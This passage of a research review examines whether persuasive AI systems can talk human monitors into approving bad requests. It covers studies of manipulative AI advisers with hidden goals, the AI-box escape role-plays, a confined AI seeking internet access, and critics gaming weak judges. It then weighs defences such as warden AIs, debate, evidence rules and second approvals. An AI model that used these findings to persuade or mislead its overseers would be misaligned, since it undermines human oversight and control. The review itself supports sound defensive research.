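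The lawyers were also persuading their own clients. The public defenders' clients pleaded guilty much more often, and Anderson and Heaton think that many avoided a murder conviction by admitting a lesser charge. In Las Vegas, fewer than 5% of felony cases went to trial, so the lawyers there mostly bargained with prosecutors. But they all worked for the same office and drew their cases from the same pool, which makes the Las Vegas gap a better measure of individual skill than the Philadelphia one.

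Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compared defendants within the same case in San Francisco, which holds much of the evidence constant. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of prison sentences by 10%, compared with court-appointed private lawyers.

In Philadelphia, better representation had little effect on whether defendants were convicted of something, but it greatly affected how serious a crime they were convicted of and how long their sentences were. The evidence may have settled whether there would be a conviction but left the seriousness of the crime and the sentence open to argument. If so, the case itself, rather than the judge's wariness, limited what a lawyer could achieve.

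These results could understate what a skilled AI would achieve with a human monitor. A monitor usually hears only the AI system's side. The private lawyers in Philadelphia also couldn't afford to prepare every case thoroughly, whereas an AI system can write a detailed justification for every request at very little expense.

### What happens when people check an AI by questioning it?

Questioning an AI about its answer is an obvious way to check it, but also gives the AI more chances to persuade. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried this while using GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The consultants were trained for this kind of work and were looking for mistakes, but they had no reason to suspect deliberate deception.

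The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies into Aristotle's three categories of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. When a consultant first pushed back, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support its answer. Under further pressure it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept its original conclusion. If the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of tactics.

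The study describes the pressure on the consultants much better than it measures its effect. Walsh doesn't report how often they accepted a wrong answer, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether a less insistent model would have done better or worse. The coding is also hard to interpret, because showing calculations counted as an appeal to credibility, and an honest adviser with the right answer would show them too. The size of the study is unclear as well. Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, gives the number of consultants as 244, and the 72 may be those who tried to check the model's answers.

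Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, doubts that the business case had a correct answer. He points out that the model dates from 2023, and thinks it was only doing what people do when asked to justify their work. This is a fair objection to calling the model's behaviour manipulative, but it doesn't make the consultants' method safer, because someone who receives a fluent justification still has to find out whether it is true.

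Longer questioning was associated with worse decisions in at least one other study. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talked to a language model before answering factual questions. People who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that talking to the model misled anyone, but it also doesn't support the idea that more questioning exposes more errors.

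Recchia and colleagues then ran their own small experiment, in which 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right, while people who had talked to it got 69%. They must have rejected its correct answers more often than they caught its mistakes.

### Does independent research help?

People can also check an AI's answers against other sources. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told them the answers were usually, but not always, right. For each question, participants said how confident they were, read the model's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave their final judgement. They were wary of mistakes, but not of deliberate deception.

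After hours of research, participants got 74% of the questions right. They would have got 75% by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave without checking. When the model was wrong, their confidence in its answer still rose after the research, though by less than when it was right.

Many participants seem to have taken a failure to find contradictions as strong evidence that the model was right. One found nothing that disputed the model's answer and concluded that it must be right. Finding nothing is only weak evidence if the search would probably have missed an error. Suppose 75% of answers are right, and 20 minutes of research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. An answer that survives the research then has a 79% chance of being right, only four points more than before.

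Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help, and this group got 73% right. Specialists reviewed the lists that accompanied wrong answers and judged that only 39% of the questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth. Even a model that isn't deceptive can be bad at helping people find its mistakes.

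In this experiment, GPT-4 wrote a single answer and never argued back. The participants trusted it because they knew it was usually right, so persuading them might not have taken much skill. Few of them knew the fields the questions came from, and Recchia and colleagues caution that experts might resist better.

### Do persuasive explanations lead to worse decisions?

AI systems often explain their conclusions, and people tend to assume that the explanation will help them spot a bad conclusion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants had to judge whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone's income was above a certain level. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

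Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions became no more accurate. The more persuasive explanations also seemed to make it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. We would expect this from the Bayesian argument if the model can explain a wrong prediction as convincingly as a right one.

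These participants saw the correct answer after every decision, which should have helped them learn when to distrust the AI. But the AI was right most of the time, so following it was often sensible. Nobody had warned them, either, that the explanations might be written to persuade.

An adviser with its own agenda is more dangerous. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to make imaginary choices about purchases or personal problems with an AI's help. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. One version of the AI tried to help, another secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same with a list of established psychological tactics to draw on. Participants had no warning of this.

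For personal problems, people switched to a harmful option 42% of the time with either manipulative version and 13% of the time with the helpful one. For purchases, the rates were about 60% and 30%. (Sabour and colleagues give the last figure as both 28.3% and 35.8%.) Most people still described the manipulative advisers as helpful.

The extra tactics did not increase the rate of harmful choices. The AI may already have been able to persuade people without the list, or the tactics may have made people suspicious. In the purchasing task, 29% of people whose AI had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those whose AI didn't, which fits the backfire curve. But each group had only about 40 people, so the difference is around six participants, and the choices were imaginary.

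### What can we learn from the AI-box role-plays?

The AI-box role-plays were an attempt to test people who, unlike these participants, had set out to refuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, began them in 2002, after others argued that people could keep a dangerous AI safe by confining it to a computer and talking to it only through text.

One person plays the confined AI and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper must keep taking part but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player can't offer rewards outside the game. Afterwards the players announce who won but keep the conversation secret.

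Yudkowsky won the first two games. He later played three more for larger sums, winning one and losing two, and then stopped. In 2013 another player, who used the name Tuxedage, reported losing a game and then winning two.

These results can show that such persuasion is possible, but not how often it succeeds. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, his three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. But they came from a small community with a strong interest in AI, and they had volunteered because they were confident that nobody could persuade them. Players also choose which games to report.

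Because the conversations are secret, nobody else can judge what changed the gatekeepers' minds or whether it would work on other people. The stakes were also low, since a gatekeeper who gave in released nothing and lost only some pride or money. Someone guarding a real system might be much more stubborn. Yudkowsky did worse when more money was at stake, though with only five games this could easily be chance.

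The gatekeepers were nevertheless very wary compared with the usual subjects of persuasion research. They knew what the other player wanted, had said beforehand that they would refuse, and only had to keep saying no. If the reports are accurate, those conditions don't guarantee a refusal, even when the persuader is human.

### How does a human monitor differ from a voter?

Experiments on political persuasion usually measure how far people move along a scale, but a monitor has to approve a request or refuse it. Suppose she approves requests when she is at least 90% sure they are safe. An argument that raises her confidence from 85% to 91% changes her decision, but a larger shift from 30% to 60% does not. Persuasive skill therefore matters most for borderline requests. An AI system that can choose what to ask for can also ask for a little less to keep its requests borderline.

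The point at which a monitor should approve a request depends on what mistakes cost. A voter who backs the wrong candidate bears almost none of the consequences alone, but a monitor who refuses a good request holds up other people's work. Suppose that refusing a good request costs £100 in delays and approving a bad one does £10,000 of damage. The monitor should then approve any request with less than about a 1% chance of being bad. If she initially puts the chance at 5%, the AI's argument has to cut the odds that the request is bad to about a fifth before she should approve it. In practice she may be more lenient, because colleagues will complain about a delay at once, while the damage from a bad approval may take months to appear.

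A voter decides once every few years, but a monitor may decide many times a day and has to read the argument each time. Repetition can make people warier. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that their quiz takers followed the AI less as the quiz went on because they had begun to recognise its style or because its novelty had worn off. But those quiz takers often received bad advice. Suppose a monitor handles 10,000 requests a year and ten of them are bad. If she approves three of the ten and later finds out about one, she has one reminder that the AI can mislead her and 9,990 requests that gave her no reason for concern.

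She would then be in much the same position as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who knew that the model was usually right and relied on its record when they couldn't judge an answer themselves. The AI's developer would also have 10,000 examples of which requests she approved. If it used them to train the next version, it would reward whatever got a request approved, including arguments that worked only because she couldn't check them.

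## Can people be trained to resist persuasion?

A developer can train an AI system on the requests a monitor has approved, so employers may want to train the monitor too. Training has made people harder to fool in many experiments, but the benefit often shrinks within weeks, and it was tiny in a trial with nearly 20,000 hospital employees. Most of the evidence comes from studies of the public judging news headlines and employees facing staged frauds. These employees were gatekeepers because they controlled keys and computers, but checking requests was not their main job.

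### How does inoculation work?

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation in the early 1960s, by analogy with vaccines. He chose beliefs that almost everyone held but had never had to defend, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Participants first read a weak argument against the belief, which warned them that it might be attacked and gave them a reason to prepare. They then read a rebuttal, which showed them how to answer. When they later met a stronger attack, they kept more of their belief than people who had read only arguments in its favour. They also resisted arguments that the rebuttal hadn't covered.

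Researchers now use inoculation mostly against misinformation. Some give people a text that rebuts one false claim in advance, while others teach people to recognise techniques that many false claims share. In the online game Bad News, players spread false stories on a simulated social network and learn six techniques, including conspiratorial reasoning. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues used five short videos to teach people about techniques such as emotionally manipulative language (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022).

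Learning to recognise persuasion techniques should suit a monitor better than preparing rebuttals, because she can't prepare one for every request an AI system might make. But this training helps only if the persuader uses techniques she can recognise. AI persuaders have done well by packing conversations with factual claims, and someone who has learned to spot emotional language may see nothing wrong with those claims.

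### Do trained people judge better, or just distrust more?

If people reject more false claims after training, they may have become better judges or merely more suspicious of everything. A test that contains only false claims can't distinguish the two. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators, separates them by also counting how often people reject true claims. Suppose a monitor gets 100 good requests and 100 bad ones:

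| | Bad requests she refuses | Good requests she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 10 |
| After training that only makes her stricter | 90 | 30 |
| After training that improves her judgement | 90 | 10 |

*Illustrative figures. In the standard model, she is equally good at telling requests apart in the first two rows.*

The difference matters most when bad requests are rare. Take the monitor who handles 10,000 requests a year and approves three of the ten bad ones. Each wrongful refusal causes £100 of delay. If training only makes her stricter, she will approve one bad request instead of three but refuse about 2,000 more good ones. The extra refusals cost £200,000, so the training is worthwhile only if each bad approval does more than £100,000 of damage.

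The average results for inoculation look fairly good. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 42,530 people. Inoculation reduced belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and improved people's ability to tell it from true information by 0.20. However, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, 2025) argues that at least 11 of the 31 studies behind the first figure should have been excluded, mostly because they measured something else. The second figure comes from only 12 studies, and Loughnan's main objection to it is that it omits at least two that should have been included.

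Researchers disagree more sharply about the games. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game. Players called more of the news false, whether or not it was, and became no better at telling true news from false. An experiment reported in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* had much the same result.

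Supporters of inoculation responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more distrustful in general. But Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group and could share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation. He also cites an independent 2024 study that found more scepticism but no better discrimination.

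The larger analysis is good evidence that inoculation can improve people's judgement of the kinds of headline it covered. It is much weaker evidence that inoculation would help against a capable AI persuader, which has good reason to avoid obvious signs of manipulation. The participants also had little at stake, and a headline can't answer their objections as an AI could.

### How quickly does the benefit fade?

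In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed 11,759 members of the public for about a month in five experiments. One group read a text that prepared them for a misleading petition about climate science. The text's effect was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The game Bad News had a similar effect at first, 0.78, but after nine days it had fallen to 0.24, too small to distinguish from zero. The videos could still have an effect after a month.

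The text probably persuaded people as well as helping them resist the petition. Those who read the text and then the petition ended up with a higher estimate of scientific agreement than they had at the start.

People's memory of the training predicted how long its effects lasted better than their motivation to resist did. Reading the text again after eight days clearly improved memory three weeks later, but not motivation. People who read it twice also seemed more resistant than those who read it once, though the difference was not statistically significant. A monitor may therefore need regular reminders of what she learned, even if she is still determined to do her job well.

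### Do trained employees refuse a stranger?

Social engineering means getting access to a system by manipulating the people who control it. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had 31 people visit 118 employees in their offices and ask for their office keys. Half the employees, chosen at random, had received information about such attacks and how to deal with them. 37.0% of the informed employees gave up their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others.

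Training reduced compliance by about two-fifths, but more than a third of the trained employees still gave their key to a stranger. Half of the strangers claimed authority, a standard persuasive tactic, but this made no significant difference.

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by the same team, tested how long the effects of training last. Four students phoned 48 researchers at a Dutch university, told them their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program. Some researchers had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed reminder to verify all requests.

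| Training | People called | Ran the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 46% |
| One week earlier | 11 | 9% |
| Two weeks earlier | 11 | 55% |

*Figures from Bullée and colleagues.*

Only one person complied in the group tested a week after training, compared with six in the group tested after two weeks, which is too small a difference to show that training stops working after a week. Bullée and colleagues also counted anyone who couldn't remember the materials as untrained. People who remember a leaflet may be more careful in general, so this probably made the training look better than it was. Still, the lack of any visible benefit after two weeks fits the decay that Maertens and colleagues measured in much larger groups.

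The callers and visitors followed scripts, and the callers were undergraduates. More skilled persuaders might have overcome the training more often, but neither experiment compared persuaders of clearly different skill.

### Why did phishing training do so little in a hospital?

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send fake ones and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this method for eight months on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked. Employees knew that such tests happened, but not when.

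On average, the click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the control group. The email's topic affected the click rate far more than training did.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
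| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

*Share who clicked, for six of the ten emails. The last column is a simple average of the four training groups in Ho and colleagues' results.*

Choosing a believable pretext is part of a fraudster's skill. Employees in the training groups clicked on the vacation email more than 25 times as often as on the login email, so the returns to that skill were large. The warnings about AI in political conversations roughly halved the AI's effect, but this training lowered the click rate by at most about three percentage points for any email in the table and barely lowered it for the most successful one.

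One reason the results were so much worse than in the key experiment is that many people in the training groups received no training. They saw a lesson only if they clicked, and only 9,049 of roughly 15,800 did. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. By contrast, people received the leaflets on social engineering before the attack, and the card holder kept the message in view.

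The requests were also different. Someone who learns never to give a key to a stranger can easily follow that rule, but a nurse or an accountant can't avoid clicking on links altogether. A human monitor is more like the hospital employees, because monitors routinely handle requests, most of which are legitimate.

Differences in method probably also account for some of the gap. Small experiments can easily exaggerate an effect, and many studies of security training don't measure behaviour. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* describes a meta-analysis of 69 studies, most of which measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions. The average benefit was 0.75 standard deviations, but it was only 0.36, and not statistically significant, when researchers compared the behaviour of trained people with that of a separate untrained group.

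More training might not solve the problem. Hospital employees also took a required annual security course, and those who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who were overdue. Interactive lessons, which asked questions about an example email, look more promising. People who had completed one were 19% less likely to click later than people who had been shown one but not finished it. People who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues found no such benefit from completing a lesson that people only had to read, which is some evidence that the questions helped.

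Neither the hospital trial nor the key and telephone experiments measured wrongful refusals. Ho and colleagues didn't record whether trained employees ignored more genuine emails, and nobody with a legitimate reason asked for the office keys. So we can't tell whether the employees who resisted had become better at telling genuine requests from deceptive ones or just more suspicious.

### Do people believe they can be fooled?

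People may ignore training because they think only others need it. CREST's *Psychological manipulation* describes a survey in which Dutch academics predicted how they would respond to the same two frauds. None expected to install software for an unknown caller, and only 3% expected to hand a stranger their office key. In the experiments, 40% of untrained employees installed the software and 59% handed over the key. (The two papers give slightly different figures.) The survey and the experiments involved different people, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

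In 2002 the psychologist Brad Sagarin and colleagues tested a way to remove this confidence. They taught people to distinguish advertisements featuring real experts from those featuring false authorities, such as an actor with no relevant expertise. Training made the misleading advertisements less persuasive and the legitimate ones more so, which suggests that people became better judges of advertisements rather than more distrustful in general. Participants resisted most when the researchers first showed them that a misleading advertisement had fooled them.

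The hospital lessons did something similar, since each began with a notice that the employee had fallen for a fake email. This apparently wasn't enough to make most of them more careful, perhaps because so many closed the page immediately. A good record is also weak evidence that someone will resist the next attempt. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth, and 56% of all employees clicked at least once. Similarly, a monitor who has never knowingly approved a bad request may not yet have heard the argument that would persuade her.

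### Does practice against an AI help?

Training people to use AI carefully has produced some gains, at least on a quiz. In *Think First, Verify Always* (2025), Aydin gave 76 American adults a three-minute lesson that taught them to think for themselves before relying on AI and to check important claims elsewhere. Another 75 had a lesson on ordinary computer security. On a quiz straight afterwards, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%.

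The quiz tested resistance to persuasion only indirectly, because no AI argued with anyone. Several questions asked how to respond to a suspicious email, and the best answer was to check with the supposed sender, which the lesson had just recommended. The largest gain was on ethical questions, such as whether a company should publish the names of employees who click on phishing links. The hospital trial gives reason to doubt that a better quiz score means better decisions at work.

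Understanding AI may not protect people much either. In *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024), people played a quiz game with hints from Llama 2, a now very dated language model. Players knew that hints could be misleading but still followed 33% of the false ones. Some would have chosen those answers anyway, but players who had already chosen the right answer switched about 17% of the time when a hint then argued for a wrong one. People at a machine-learning conference did no better than a group made up mainly of high-school students, although the conference group played only 48 games.

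Experience during the game did change how players behaved. Those who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were more likely to follow later hints and less likely to reject false ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in how readily players trusted hints rather than in how well they told true hints from false ones. If practice works in the same way, a monitor who trains mostly on deceptive requests will later catch more of them but also refuse more honest ones.

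Practice would probably improve her judgement only if it included strong arguments for both good and bad requests, and she was told afterwards which were which. Without such feedback, people showed no clear sign of learning to distrust AI advisers that kept misleading them. Active practice may help employees deal with phishing. In a dissertation by Xiaowei Chen, employees who trained by role-playing later reported more fake phishing emails than untrained employees did. But so did employees who had a different kind of training, so the active practice may not have been what helped.

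None of these trials had people practise against an AI as persuasive as the best current models. Such practice might show a monitor how easily a false argument can convince her, which she needs to know to judge how much an argument proves. But the debaters who trained against AI improved slightly, if at all, and they were learning to persuade rather than to resist. Doing well in training may also lead a monitor to underestimate a later model that is more persuasive than the one she practised against.

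## Which working arrangements protect a human monitor?

Since the benefits of training often fade within weeks, an employer may do better to change the conditions in which a monitor decides. Researchers have tested three such changes with human listeners: warnings from a second AI, an opposing AI that argues back, and shorter, slower messages. Banks routinely use fixed rules and require a second signature, but the evidence that these measures would stop a persuasive AI is indirect. Waiting periods, rotating monitors and restricting access to new models are still proposals.

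### Can a second AI warn people about the first?

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 paid volunteers make four decisions, each after talking to an AI. They chose whom to hire, which strategy to pitch to a board, which fund to invest in, and how much of their computer a coding assistant could access. In two randomly chosen conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the person's whole home directory for a simple website project. Some participants had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could privately advise them after each turn. The warden couldn't block messages or see the first AI's private reasoning.

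The AI with a hidden goal got a decision that served that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Its success rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points for three of the decisions, but by only 19 for hiring, where the drop could have been due to chance. The warden was a weaker model than the one it watched, so an employer may not need a trusted AI as capable as the one under supervision.

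The warden also put people off honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, the share of people who made the right decision was 8.6 percentage points lower with a warden. In the hiring task, the warden too often misclassified discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. The figure overstates some of the harm, because people who hesitated to give a harmless coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it particular files instead, which a security team might prefer.

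The monitor in the earlier example handles 10,000 requests a year, ten of them bad. If a warden affected her decisions by the same amounts, it would stop three or four bad requests and make her refuse about 860 good ones. If each wrongful refusal causes £100 of delay, the warden is worthwhile only if a bad approval does more than about £25,000 of damage. An employer could lower the cost by using the warden only for requests that could do serious harm.

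Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model took the person's place. The 14 scenarios included a confined AI asking its safety operator for internet access. In the main comparison, a warden cut the success rate of AIs with hidden goals from 34.7% to 12.3%, and that of harmless AIs by 14.8 points. The weakest wardens did nearly as well as the strongest, holding persuaders to 13.5% compared with 10.8%. Letting the warden explain its concern made more difference than using a stronger warden. In a separate comparison, persuaders succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain than when it could only signal a risk. But the simulated listeners followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so these results are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how a human monitor would behave.

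The human results have limits too. The volunteers had no warning about the AI unless the warden gave one, and they had little to lose. Each decision had only about 30 conversations with a warden and 30 without. The experiment can't show whether the advice helped or whether just having a security adviser made people more careful. No one had trained the persuading model against the warden, so a model with that training might do better.

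*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger benefit from warnings that named the tactic. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from an AI that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. People without warnings moved 15.3 points towards that belief on a 100-point scale. The others saw a notice after the AI's third reply, along with expandable labels that explained its manipulative messages. They moved 3.3 points, 78% less.

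However, the labels came from the manipulating AI itself. Smith and colleagues had told it to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and their interface displayed its choice. When tactics had to be identified from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. The 78% is therefore closer to the benefit of a perfect detector than to that of any existing one.

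The warden helped even without access to the persuader's plan, perhaps because it had an easier job. It only had to notice that something was wrong, and it could also comment on the decision, as when it told one investor to stick to their calculations. Some of its benefit may have come from this second opinion, so a monitor who simply obeys a warden has moved her trust from one AI to another.

Warnings didn't make people check much. Only 1.1% of the warned participants' messages to the AI asked for sources or proof, and about 40% showed no resistance.

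### Does it help to hear from an opposing AI?

If people rarely ask for proof, another AI could raise the objections for them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The three researchers expected refuting a lie to be easier than telling a convincing one. Debate also makes the judge somewhat wary from the start, because she knows that one of the two AIs must be wrong.

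Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19, who judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the latest test with human judges, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and were chosen so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

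| Study | Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

*Share of judgments that were correct. Guessing would give 50%.*

In Rahman and colleagues' study, the single adviser did the most harm to people who were already right. When it argued against their correct answer, they gave that answer up about half the time. In debates, where one side always argued for the wrong answer, people gave up a correct answer only 12% to 20% of the time, depending on how confident they had been. A debate opponent can point to evidence that an adviser leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment with human advisers, judges made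 many of their errors because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

Many judges were still wrong after a debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who saw a debate started below chance and ended only a little above it. Their lower starting point gave them more room to improve than people with one adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate beat a single adviser by 15 points among people with mainstream views, but by only 5 points among sceptics, a difference that could have been due to random variation.

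In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Criticism helped the judge in three of five combinations of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish when debate fails, but a busy person could easily make the same mistake by reading two confident arguments and checking neither.

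Elasky and colleagues also found that a single independent critique gave almost all the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable. If this holds for people, a monitor could read the request and one critique, then spend the time saved checking the points in dispute.

### Rules and independent evidence

A monitor's employer can set a rule in advance that requires her to check an AI system's claims before acting on them. For example, the rule might let her grant the system wider access only if she has reproduced the fault it describes and the access expires within a day. She then has to decide whether those conditions hold, however eloquent the system is. Such a rule could therefore put a real ceiling on the returns to persuasive skill.

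Rules about evidence should work better than rules about how sure the monitor feels. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. But only 27.6% of judgments were that confident, so a rule that accepted only those would have left the rest to someone else. A confidence rule is also riskier when only one AI advises the monitor. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a single adviser made people with mainstream views more confident even when they stayed wrong.

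Checking a request against independent evidence protects a monitor only if the check would expose a bad request and she carries it out properly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives each kind of failure its own error rate. Suppose a check misses 5% of false claims when she does it correctly, she makes a mistake 10% of the time, and a mistaken check catches nothing. Then 14.5% of false claims will get through. A better check would help little if most failures come from mistakes in carrying it out, so her employer needs to measure both rates.

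The main drawback of a strict rule is that it blocks good requests nobody foresaw. So someone has to be able to grant exceptions, and it would be safer if that person had not taken part in the conversation with the AI.

### Would shorter messages help?

The evidence for limiting message length comes mainly from a contest between AI and expert persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and message length, it no longer beat coached debaters but still matched them, so a length limit removes only part of the danger. Such a limit may also do less when the argument is sound, since halving an AI's replies made little difference when it was debunking conspiracy theories.

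Length can also mislead an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, and the judge then remained reliable for much longer than without a critic. But the limits sometimes kept the critic from explaining a point clearly. A monitor with a complicated request would face the same problem, so she might set a short limit for the AI's argument and a separate one for the evidence.

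A weaker model could also rephrase the AI's messages before the monitor reads them. This proposal is untested and would probably help less than a length limit. Rephrasing removes carefully chosen wording, but AI seems to persuade mostly through the number of claims it makes, and a faithful paraphrase would keep them all. An unfaithful one might drop a detail the monitor needs.

### How much does a second approval add?

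Suppose a request needs approval from two monitors, each of whom gives in to 1% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, one bad request in 10,000 will get past both, compared with one in 100 for a single monitor. But if an argument that persuades the first monitor nearly always persuades the second, two monitors are hardly safer than one.

| If the first monitor gives in, chance that the second does too | Bad requests that both approve, out of 10,000 |
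|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 95% | 95 |

*Illustrative figures. Each monitor alone would approve 100.*

Many of the same arguments may well persuade different monitors, since AI gained little from tailoring its political arguments to each listener. A third monitor would add little protection if the arguments that persuade the first two persuade almost everyone.

An employer can reduce the overlap by giving the two monitors different information. The second monitor could see the request and the evidence but not the AI's argument, and decide before learning what the first thought. Results from Carro and colleagues partly support deciding separately. When people discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy stayed about the same (63.0% before and 62.2% after). When the researchers combined separate judgments and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy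 was 65.3%, though they had too few groups to be sure the difference was real.

Discussion was riskier in panels of copies of one AI model. A judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one who alone had the wrong answer gave it up 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, so an employer who uses AI as the second approver has some reason to choose a different model from the first.

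Requiring a second monitor's approval takes more staff time and blocks more good requests. If each monitor wrongly refuses 10% of good requests and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve blocks 19% of good requests.

### Waiting and rotation

A waiting period gives the monitor time to check claims and think of objections away from the AI. The argument's effect may not wear off by itself. A night's break seemed to weaken terrorism suspects' rapport with their interviewers, but part of a chatbot's effect on opinions can last for weeks. Neither result comes from a test of waiting periods. One proposal would allow a person at most one message to the AI every four minutes, with an hour's break after each hour. Such limits would be expensive for routine work. Even at £20 per delay, delaying all 10,000 requests would cost £200,000 a year.

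Rotating monitors would stop an AI from spending months learning which arguments a particular monitor accepts, but it would also remove people who had begun to recognise how that AI misleads them. Developers could get much of the benefit with less of this drawback by preventing the AI from remembering individual monitors while the monitors keep shared notes. Those notes should include refusals, so that each monitor knows when another has already refused a request.

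### Should researchers look for the techniques that work?

Tom Davidson proposed a more ambitious defence in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022). Researchers would train an AI, in a secure setting, to convince people of statements that the researchers know to be true or false. A second AI would study the conversations and describe any manipulative techniques in terms people can understand. The researchers would then teach monitors about these techniques and train simpler AI detectors to flag them. They would repeat the process for each new generation of AI and never release the version trained to manipulate.

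Davidson's proposal mainly targets what he calls symmetric techniques, which work almost as well for false claims as for true ones. A monitor who could recognise them would know which arguments to discount. Under the proposal, she would also learn how often she can be fooled, because the researchers know which statements are false.

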